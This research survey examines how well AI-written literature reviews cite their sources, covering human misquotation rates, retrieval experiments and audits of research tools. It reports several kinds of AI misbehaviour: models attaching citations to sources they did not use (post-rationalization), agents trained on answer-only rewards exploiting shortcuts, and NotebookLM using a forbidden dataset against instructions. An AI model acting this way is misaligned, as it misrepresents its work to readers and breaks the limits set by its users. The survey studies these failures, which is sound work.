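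One chain in AI-Q shows how an invented claim can become harder to detect as it moves along. The chain concerns Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service for running software on groups of machines.

1. A researcher agent explained how to make GKE add and remove machines on a daily or weekly timetable. It gave the exact commands, with options that do not appear in Google's documentation, and cited the real documentation page on automatic scaling.
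2. The orchestrator condensed this into a brief recommendation to set "scheduled bounds" through "managed capabilities" and to match the schedule to business hours. It kept the researcher's citation and cited a second page of the same documentation.

The first version was at least easy to test, since anyone who ran the commands would probably have got an error message. The second version contains no commands to run, and it sounds like something the documentation would cover. It also passed the orchestrator's test because it agreed with the researcher's note. The program found the fault only when it went back a step and compared the note with the researcher's own material.

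Hirsch and colleagues reduced some of these errors by telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. The share of fully supported sentences rose by about five points, as it had with the single-document extracts, and sentences that had lost their citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. The researcher agents' share of the remaining errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The instruction could not have prevented the invented GKE commands, because they had a citation.

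### How often human authors misquote their sources

Human authors also cite works that do not support their claims. Long before language models, F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with this warning. In research on the problem, a "quotation" is any claim that an author attributes to a source, even if it is a paraphrase.

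Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). The studies usually sorted errors into three kinds:

- Major errors, at 8.0%, seriously misrepresent the source. One article made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the condition.
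- Minor errors, at 7.8%, get a detail wrong without contradicting the claim. One article referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.
- Secondary quotations, at 5.3%, cite a work that was itself citing the original, such as a review article.

The estimates come from different subsets of the studies, so they do not add up to the total. Results also varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

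There was no sign of improvement over time. An earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%, but the fall to 16.9% reflects a change in counting. Articles often cite the same reference more than once, and the newer analysis allows for this when a study counted only references. Applying the same correction to the 28 older studies gives 17.0%.

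The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all predate ChatGPT, and the figures describe human authors working without it. Most of the quotations come from peer-reviewed articles, which editors and reviewers had a chance to correct, whereas the AI audits examined unedited output.

Major errors most closely match Jeong's wrong-paper citations. The human rate of 8.0% is below the pooled AI rates of 10.6% and 15.9%, but close to DeepSeek-V4's 7.6% under the second judge. The best of the three models was roughly in the human range for this kind of error, although the methods differ too much for a firm ranking.

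The 30% of unsupported statements that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o is not directly comparable with the 16.9% from the human studies. SourceCheckup tested every statement in an answer, while the human studies checked only claims that already had a reference, so they did not measure how often authors left out a needed one. Jeong's 46.7% of partly supporting citations has no good human counterpart either, because a paper can support only half of a claim even when the claim contains no factual slip that raters would record as a minor error.

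AI-written reviews can also repeat human misquotations. If a published review misreports a trial and an AI tool repeats the error, citing the review, the new sentence matches its source. Only someone who went back to the trial would see the error.

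## Does a supporting citation show where the claim came from?

A cited source can support a claim even if the model never used it to write the claim. The model may have produced the claim from memory and then picked a passage that agrees with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to write it.

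In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin". One retrieved document says Berlin is the capital, and another says it has the best nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document, citing that document is correct and faithful. If the model answered from memory and cited the first document because it supported the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader would see the same text in both cases. Citing the second document because it contains the word "Berlin" would be unfaithful and incorrect. The last two cases are post-rationalization.

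Some tools add citations to a finished draft, which *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) treats as one of two standard approaches. Wallat and colleagues call citations added this way unfaithful by design. A model that writes its citations along with the text may cite faithfully, but nothing guarantees it.

### When the difference matters to a reader

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish sources that agree with a model's output from training documents that influenced it. The same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it. A reader who opens the cited paper and finds that it establishes the claim has verified the claim, wherever the model got it. The claim's origin matters more to a developer who wants to correct the model's errors, or to anyone deciding which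 authors deserve credit.

Where a claim came from can still affect the reader of a literature review. A model that starts with an answer and looks for a match may pass over studies that disagree, so every citation can be correct while the selection is one-sided. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confirmation bias, in which the agent reaches a conclusion from memory and then searches to confirm it. Readers who take a citation as a sign that the tool found the claim in the literature will also be misled if the claim came from the model's memory, which may be out of date.

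### The planting test

Since faithful and unfaithful citations look the same, Wallat and colleagues altered the retrieved passages and checked whether the citations changed. They reasoned that irrelevant text should not change which source a faithful model cites for the same statement. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia.

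1. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages and attached citations to particular phrases.
2. The researchers copied one cited phrase, usually only a few words long, to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

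The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was in a randomly chosen document, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The test covered a single model and had no comparison run without the planted phrase. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited both the altered passage and the original source.

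### A controlled repeat

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could gain a citation only by displacing another. They copied the longest four-word sequence, by character count, from each sentence.

In one case, researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

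To isolate the effect of the planted words, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | words not planted)

Khan and Bhuyan's main condition used retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The second term is zero here because removing the four words restores the original input, and they ran the model so that the same input always gives the same output. On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 citations (14.0%) moved. The rate was 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, and 14.8% on HAGRID. All three datasets draw on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses web text, the rate was 2.9%. They summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but on QAMPARI it was one in 11.

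The control made a large difference when the answer already cited the altered passage for another sentence. On Natural Questions, answers produced without the planted words cited that passage in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. With the planted words, the new answers cited it somewhere in 58 of 69 cases (84%), which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the attributable rate was 13.0%.

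The main rate may be so far below the 57% for Command R+ because of the different model and the limit of one citation per sentence. The control does not explain the gap, since it subtracts nothing in the main condition. Wallat and colleagues also left out answers that did not repeat the phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case.

Both tests measure how easily a citation can be moved. They do not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because in ordinary use nobody pastes an answer's words into another passage. The model's first citation, to the Ledger article, may have been faithful. A citation that stays in place may still be post-rationalized, since a model that recalled Ledger's name from memory could keep choosing the article as the best match. So the true rate of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than one in seven.

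Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage might count as following instructions, since they had prompted the model to answer only from the passages and the altered one did contain some of the claim's words. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this reading fits. It does not justify the citation in the Ledger example, because the four added words do not identify his role or the film.

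### Changing the facts in the passages

A different test comes closer to measuring how often cited claims come from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, often a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false value has used the passages, and one that repeats the original has relied on memory. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037, the original date, and cited two of the altered passages.

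Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Larger Qwen models generally had higher rates, but none had more than 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not extend to leading models. In the four larger models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend heavily on how far the false year is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lowest figure is probably the most informative. The rate at the standard distance was 18.7% in an earlier version of the test, because the researchers had changed the passages but left the original year in some of their titles.

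Even the lowest figure comes from passages that contradict the model's memory. Normally the passage and the memory agree, and then this test cannot show which one the model used. A model that has an answer in memory does not necessarily rely on it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those 220.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking whether a source supports a claim cannot reveal where the claim came from. For correct citations this is true by definition, because the source supports the claim whether or not the model used it. Their experiment adds less evidence than they suggest. After the edit, the cited passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory, but the automatic checkers still did about as well as chance. A better checker could have caught those contradictions, though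 it would still accept a correct citation to a source the model hadn't used.

### Training on correct answers

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that earn a reward, usually for a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan asked whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They tested three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they could compare each agent with the original model. Every model received the same five passages per question.

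| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The figures are attributable rates in the main condition, so lower is better. No agent did detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than the base model's (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

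The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, an improvement of that size would have roughly halved the base rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but useful gain.

The most likely explanation is that these agents earned full reward in training for a right answer even when they cited the wrong passage. But the test also did not let the agents run their own searches, as they had learned to do, which may have changed their behavior. Search-R1, for example, declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model. The study also did not include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the rewards.

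Rewarding only the answer may slightly improve citation correctness. In *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains agents on visual documents, citation precision rose slightly without a citation reward but soon levelled off. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that answer-only rewards often lead agents to exploit shortcuts and hallucinate, so it also rewards correct citations and complete chains of evidence.

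Guo and colleagues instead reward the use of evidence. During training, their method calculates how likely the agent's next step is with the newly retrieved text visible and with it hidden, and rewards steps that the text made more likely. They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter agent:

| Reward | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% |
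| Evidence use only | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% |

Rewarding evidence use alone made the agent respond more to all retrieved text, including unhelpful text. The combined reward made it more selective. The experiment did not test citations, but it suggests that training can make a model rely more on its sources if the reward measures that reliance.

### What triggers a citation inside one small model

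van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then used activation patching, which means copying the internal signals at one point in the model from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

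score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is that preference in one run. When the researchers copy signals into the irrelevant run, a score of 1 means the patch fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means it had no effect.

The decision to cite depended on many components throughout the model and was easier to disrupt than to restore. Corrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

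An early step appeared to mark "Uganda" as a name found in both the document and the question. Changing the signal at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The signal at the answer was not among the most decisive. van Dort and Heuss infer that shallow name matching can produce a citation alongside the answer, regardless of how the model reached the answer. That would fit the Heath Ledger case, in which a copied name moved the citation, though in a different model.

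Amplifying the components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions, which is good evidence that they help produce citations. On questions that needed several documents, the same change raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right set from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

The main analysis covered one small model reading one document at a time. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish that answering and citing are separate processes. The irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell them apart from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that left out its capital would be a harder test of whether the model checks more than names.

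A second study of model internals, *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), examined long reports that two small Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. The layers that researchers associate with stored knowledge were more active when citations were correct, which makes it harder to treat memory as the problem. A citation counted as correct if the source supported the claim, so the result is not direct evidence about faithfulness. But it suggests that a model can draw on both memory and a retrieved passage for the same sentence, in which case the claim has no single origin for a citation to identify.

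## How much does better retrieval improve an AI-written review?

A system that writes only from retrieved passages cannot report a finding that none of them contains. Retrieval therefore puts an upper limit on how complete a review can be:

completeness = share of relevant findings retrieved × share of retrieved findings reported

Better retrieval increases the number of relevant findings a review can include, but the writing model determines how many it does include. Suppose 20 papers each contribute one finding that belongs in a review. If the search returns eight of them, the review can cover at most 40% of the findings, however good the writing is. If a better search returns 16 but the model reports the findings from only half of those, coverage is still 40%.

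How much a review can report from its sources depends on the retrieved text, not the number of papers, because papers often describe one another's findings. If a paywall limits the system to a paper's abstract, the review can report less. The model can add facts from memory, but no retrieved source supports them.

Poor retrieval does not limit the share of a review's claims that its sources can support. A system that found only one paper could write a single accurate sentence about it and have every claim supported. Support depends on how faithfully the model reports the retrieved passages and whether it leaves out claims they don't establish. Retrieval may still affect support indirectly, since models often answer even when the passages lack the answer.

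### What OpenScholar added to GPT-4o

OpenScholar is a literature-review system from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington. *Nature* published the paper about it in February 2026. In Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the institute describes a collection of 45 million open-access papers. The preprint by Asai, He and colleagues (2024), *OpenScholar*, sets out how the system uses it:

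1. It splits the papers into 250-word passages and retrieves the 100 that best match the question. It adds results from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar and a web search of academic sites.
2. A reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together, scores each candidate. The ranking also favours highly cited papers and allows at most three passages per paper.
3. A language model drafts an answer from the top ten passages.
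4. The same model writes up to three comments on its draft and revises it. If a comment identifies missing content, the system searches again.
5. The model checks that statements needing a citation have one, and adds any that are missing.

The fifth step can attach citations to finished sentences, so it carries a risk of post-rationalization.

Asai and colleagues mainly compared OpenScholar with GPT-4o, a 2024 model now mostly of historical interest. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, their *Nature* paper put the rate of false citations at 78% to 90% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama. They found no invented papers in answers from OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter model.

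GPT-4o was also tested inside the OpenScholar pipeline, with components removed one at a time. The test used 100 computer science questions, each with a list of points that experts thought a good answer should contain. The citation score combines how many statements have adequate citations with how many citations are useful.

| Set-up | Correctness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 |
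| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o in the full pipeline | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Full pipeline without the reranker | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Full pipeline without feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Full pipeline without the final citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 |

The gain in correctness is 12.7 points on a 100-point scale, or 28% of GPT-4o's original score, although the preprint's abstract describes it as 12%. Adding retrieved passages accounts for 7.4 of those points and the rest of the pipeline for 5.3.

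Feedback cannot account for all of those 5.3 points. Reranking is part of retrieval because it selects what the model will write from. Removing it lowered the score by 5.3 points, while removing feedback lowered it by 2.6. The losses from removing each of the three components separately add up to 10.0 points, so their effects overlap and none has a fixed share. The feedback step can also start new searches, so some of its benefit may come from retrieval.

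Without the reranker, the citation score fell below that of GPT-4o with retrieved passages alone. Feedback and citation checks apparently could not make up for poorly chosen passages. Removing the reranker from OpenScholar's own small model also cut its citation score, from 47.9 to 28.2, while removing feedback raised it slightly, to 50.2.

Giving a model more passages did not always help. Llama 3.1 8B, which Asai and colleagues used as the base for their own model, gave more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but did worse with more than ten. The trained version could handle up to 20. Retrieval precision therefore matters as well as recall, especially for a small model.

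The correctness score is a flawed measure of knowledge. Only 60% of it comes from the experts' points, and the other 40% is for general features such as length, citations and excerpts. A model without retrieval is bound to lose marks for citations, so the 12.7-point difference probably overstates how much more GPT-4o got right.

Questions with one-word answers avoid this problem. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, retrieved passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.8% to 75.1%, and the full pipeline added nothing further (74.8%). On a set of true-or-false scientific claims, accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 79.3% with retrieved passages and to 81.3% with the full pipeline.

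The *Nature* paper's headline gain is smaller than the 12.7-point gain, apparently because it concerns OpenScholar's own model. A Japanese press summary from Nature Asia (2026) gives a lead of 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2, a literature-review agent. Those figures match the point differences in the preprint, where OpenScholar's small model scored 51.1 for correctness. PaperQA2 also used retrieval, so the 5.5-point lead reflects differences in how the two systems retrieve and write rather than the effect of adding retrieval.

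### Why experts preferred the answers

In a separate test, 16 scientists compared AI answers to 108 literature questions with answers written by other experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers about half the time when it used its own small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without retrieval 31% of the time.

The scientists also scored each answer out of five. GPT-4o on its own scored highest of the three systems for organization (4.63) but won least often. OpenScholar's small model won far more often despite having the lowest organization score (3.82), and it scored higher than GPT-4o for coverage (4.30 against 4.06). This is some of the most direct evidence that experts will accept plainer writing if it has more content.

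Length explains little of scientists' preference for the OpenScholar version with the longer answers. The experts' answers averaged 424 words, and those from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447. When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the longer version's answers to about 333 words, scientists preferred them to the experts' answers or rated the two equal in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers. The researchers did not run the same test on the small model or on GPT-4o without retrieval.

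The preferences are much weaker evidence about source support. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage, 12% organization and only 9% citations. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to check many sources. Some did complain that the cited papers were outdated or less representative than others. According to Nature Asia's English release, the researchers do not believe such systems can fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

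### Five ways to supply the papers

Patel and colleagues ran a cleaner test of retrieval by changing only the source of papers in their own pipeline, which wrote related-work sections for 63 computer science papers from 2025. The pipeline searched for papers, used GPT-4.1 to filter and rank them, and used Claude Opus 4 to write the text.

Three of the five set-ups used real search services: arXiv's search and two commercial services, parallel.ai and Tavily. The other two used oracle retrieval, which gives a system the correct sources, in this case the important references from the human-written section.

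| Source of papers | Organization | Key facts covered | Important references found | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv search | .698 | .307 | .152 | .944 | .895 |
| parallel.ai | .865 | .444 | .160 | .846 | .781 |
| Tavily | .929 | .327 | .070 | .711 | .578 |
| Oracle, arXiv papers only | .782 | .487 | 1.000 | .955 | .899 |
| Oracle, all papers | .778 | .528 | 1.000 | .941 | .828 |

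The two scores for important references are perfect only because the researchers supplied those references. Giving the system all the important references raised coverage of key facts from .307 to .528, while citation precision stayed at about .94 and claim coverage fell slightly. Better sources made the sections more complete but not better supported, as expected from the ceiling argument. Citation precision was already so high with arXiv search that it had little room to improve.

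Changing the search service could still reduce support, even when the same model did the writing. With Tavily, claim coverage fell to .578 and citation precision to .711. Patel and colleagues do not explain the drop. Tavily and parallel.ai may have returned shorter extracts or less scholarly pages, which would give the model less to use.

The search service Tavily had the worst claim coverage but the best organization score, .929. An editor who judged only how well the sections read would therefore have chosen it. With the weaker model Llama-4, however, Tavily produced the lowest organization score.

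The ceiling argument needs refining, because parallel.ai covered .444 of the key facts while finding hardly any more of the important references than arXiv search did. That coverage is more than halfway from arXiv search's score to the score with full oracle retrieval. The same fact often appears in several places, so a system can miss a particular paper and still find what it reports. The reference measure also counts only links to arXiv, so it misses useful sources elsewhere.

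Even with all the important references, the system left out 47% of the key facts. Some of that loss must come from writing, because the model failed to use material it had. But the oracle did not supply references labelled unimportant, and some facts may have come only from those. The key facts also come from one human-written section, and another expert might have chosen different ones. The .528 therefore doesn't measure only how well the model used its sources.

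### The same papers with a weaker model

Patel and colleagues repeated the test using Llama-4 for every step. Given all the important references, Llama-4 covered .350 of the key facts, compared with .528 for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Its citation precision was also lower, at .796 compared with .941.

Better sources and a better model did more together than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from Llama-4 with arXiv search, which covered .241 of the key facts:

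- changing only the models added .066;
- supplying the important references added .109;
- doing both added .287.

The first of these changes also affects retrieval, because the models write the search queries and filter the results. Even so, the figures suggest that a good search helps much less when the model is weak.

Llama-4 scored higher on claim coverage, however, with .890 against .828 for the stronger pair when both used the same references. Claims can be easier to support when a model attempts less, and Llama-4's sections were much shorter with arXiv search, averaging 360 words against 618.

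A later test on 200 papers from more than 75 subject areas compared models but did not repeat the retriever swap. A pipeline using GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 scored .578 for organization and Llama-4 scored .120, but their claim coverage was almost identical (.578 and .581). The GPT-4.1 and o3 pipeline had reached .760 for claim coverage on the original 63 papers, so high support scores in computer science may not carry over to other fields.

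### How a report can score .857 and .138

OpenAI's DeepResearch scored .857 for organization but only .138 for claim coverage. This gap was possible partly because Patel and colleagues told the organization judge to assess structure, flow and clarity, and to ignore citation accuracy and breadth of coverage.

DeepResearch also cited very little. Its reports averaged 74 sentences and six in-text citations. Even if each citation also counted for the sentences on either side of it, six citations could cover at most 18 sentences, or 24% of the report. The true limit is slightly higher because sentences supported by the target paper's abstract also count. Most of the report would therefore have lacked a source even if every citation had been accurate.

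With every system restricted to arXiv, DeepResearch covered more of the key facts (.392) and found more of the important references (.187) than any other system. Despite this better retrieval, readers could not trace most of its sentences to a source, and the citations it did include were often poor, with a precision of .399.

Good organization did not require giving up claim coverage. Patel and colleagues' pipeline with GPT-4.1 and o3 had the same organization score, .857, and a claim coverage of .760. It averaged 42 citations in 70 sentences. Adding citations is not enough by itself, though. A search agent based on GPT-4.1 averaged 61 citations in only 16 sentences, but its claim coverage was .470.

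### Why OpenScholar scored near zero

OpenScholar did very badly in the same test, scoring .017 for the relevance of its sources, .008 for important references and .010 for citation precision. Its success may have depended on a search it could no longer use.

That explanation is unlikely, because Patel and colleagues restricted OpenScholar's web search to arXiv but let it keep its own index of 45 million papers. Its reports also covered 27.8% of the key facts, more than those of any other system using Llama-4 with ordinary search. A system that had retrieved almost nothing relevant would probably not have covered that many.

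The scoring is a more likely cause, because it counts a source as retrieved only if the finished report contains a valid arXiv link to it. In the sample report that Patel and colleagues reproduce, OpenScholar's references have authors, titles and journals but no links. Reports in that format would score close to zero however good the search was.

The sample also appears to contain a real error. One reference credits "Zheng, X." with a 2020 paper on economic simulations, which looks like a garbled version of work by Stephan Zheng that another system cited with a link. Llama-4, which replaced OpenScholar's own writing model in this test, may have written the reference list from memory instead of copying the retrieved records. If so, the system failed to keep track of its sources after finding them, and a better search would not have helped.

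### Changing the retriever on a fixed collection

Live search services change from day to day and search different material, which makes them hard to compare. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *BrowseComp-Plus* by testing search agents on a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Their 830 questions have short answers but take several documents to solve. Student annotators checked that the collection contained enough evidence for each one. The researchers also added documents that looked relevant but did not help.

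Researchers compared BM25, a classic method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses vectors to match meaning. Each search returned the opening text of five documents.

| Model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, Qwen3 | Citation precision, BM25 | Citation precision, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
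| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 35.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 52.1% | 64.9% |

Every model answered more questions correctly with the better retriever, and most needed fewer searches. Citation precision also rose. Here it means the share of cited documents that annotators had marked as evidence for the question, not whether a document supports the sentence that cites it. That share would be expected to rise when an agent finds more of the right documents, so the increase need not conflict with Patel and colleagues' result.

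GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave it all the evidence documents, so finding the evidence was by far its biggest problem on this task. The gap between this score and the 53% of key facts covered in related-work sections probably reflects the difference between the tasks, since answering a short question requires one fact, while writing a review requires selecting and combining many. The annotators had also removed questions that the evidence could not fully answer, so the high score was partly a result of how the questions were chosen.

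Poor retrieval did not make GPT-4.1 more cautious. With BM25, it was right only 14.6% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 69 percentage points, so it must have been confident in many wrong answers. The better retriever narrowed the gap to 55 points.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of retriever. With BM25, GPT-5 scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1, while changing the retriever added at most 22 points for any model tested. But much of GPT-5's advantage seems to have come through retrieval. It searched 23 times per question and found 61.7% of the evidence documents, while GPT-4.1 searched ten times and found 16.4%. How well an agent retrieves depends on the queries it writes and how long it keeps searching, as well as on the index.

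GPT-4.1's accuracy with the better retriever also rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents instead of seeing only the beginning. It opened fewer than two documents per question on average.

The collection is small compared with the web or the scholarly literature. Chen, Ma and colleagues added enough web pages to make it almost 100 times as large. The open model Qwen3-32B's score then fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The better retriever's lead shrank from about seven points to less than two. The researchers tested only two weak models at this scale, so the size of the effect for stronger agents is uncertain.

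Later work has extended the test. *CORE* (2026) adds two larger collections to the original, one of them containing about six million Wikipedia articles. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) replaces the index with command-line tools that an agent uses to search the same documents. *CAFE* (2026) kept the retriever fixed and trained the model instead. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers from 4.4% to 7.7%, so a model of that size still missed most questions.

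### Scholarly search and what comes after it

Search tools for scholars also differ widely in quality. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, cardiology experts rated as relevant 90% of the articles that ChatGPT-5 found, compared with 20% for Scite, a specialist research tool. The ranking varied by topic, and the ordinary PubMed database came first on one. These figures measure precision, but recall, the share of all relevant articles that a tool finds, limits how complete a review can be.

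After a system finds the right papers, how it presents them to the writing model may also matter. *ScholarStack* (2026), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, converts papers into short statements that keep their study conditions and a link to the original sentence, then groups related statements and adds summaries of what several papers jointly support. In one experiment, the same model wrote related-work sections for 64 papers either from the full text of a fixed set of references or from these structured records. The references and writing instructions were the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of how evidence is presented from the effect of how it is found.

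*ScholarStack* reports its largest quality gains on questions about several papers and on literature reviews. The review comparison is less controlled than the related-work experiment, because the system first retrieved 100 papers per review, while the deep research agent it was compared with, based on Claude Opus 4.8, cited an average of 13. The gain on reviews could come from the larger set of papers, the structured records or the different writing model.

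## How did AI tools perform against a known set of 102 articles?

A literature review can omit important papers and still look complete, so researchers need a list of what an AI tool should have found to count what it missed. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested six tools against a published, human-written review whose 102 source articles they already knew (*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, 2026).

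The review is about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern in which hot, dry air from the south flows over warm air near the ground and can lead to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. David Schultz, a co-author of the test, led the review. He and two colleagues had searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Of these, 84 mention the plume only in passing, 14 make it integral to their argument and four are specifically about it. Al Kalbani and colleagues call the last two groups, 18 articles in all, "substantial".

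The articles come from several publishers with different access rules, so the test can show where a tool lacked access. Meteorologists also use the term in conflicting ways, which a tool that only matches the phrase will miss.

### What the tools found

Five tools received the same prompt to find peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase. Three were online assistants in their deep research modes. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use a browser where the user is logged in to websites.

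| Tool | Model | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 |
| All five together | | 57 |

The combined total is a minimum, because Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16. The sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, answers from documents the user uploads. It also ran a search, but the researchers did not score the results because the tool had used the review's public dataset, against instructions.

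The researchers used entry-level paid plans, which limit how much a deep research run can search. They also did not control login and browser settings across the five runs, so the table cannot show which model searches best.

Judging the tools against all 102 articles is harsh, because most reviews could leave out many of the passing mentions without much harm. The 18 substantial articles matter more. The tools found between four and 12 of these, so even the best result missed a third of the articles a review would most need.

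The total also depends heavily on one journal. *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles and 22 of the 45 that no tool found. A topic with a different mix of journals could give a very different result.

### What a library login changed

Al Kalbani and colleagues then ran a more controlled test, giving Codex and Claude Code the same prompt twice, once without an institutional login and once after signing in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

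| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| The 62 from Wiley | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Share of those before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Share of those from 2020 on | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Besides paywalls, the AI tools faced limits on searching. Web of Science requires a subscription, and even subscribers can search only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183. But Google Scholar limits automated use and interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots.

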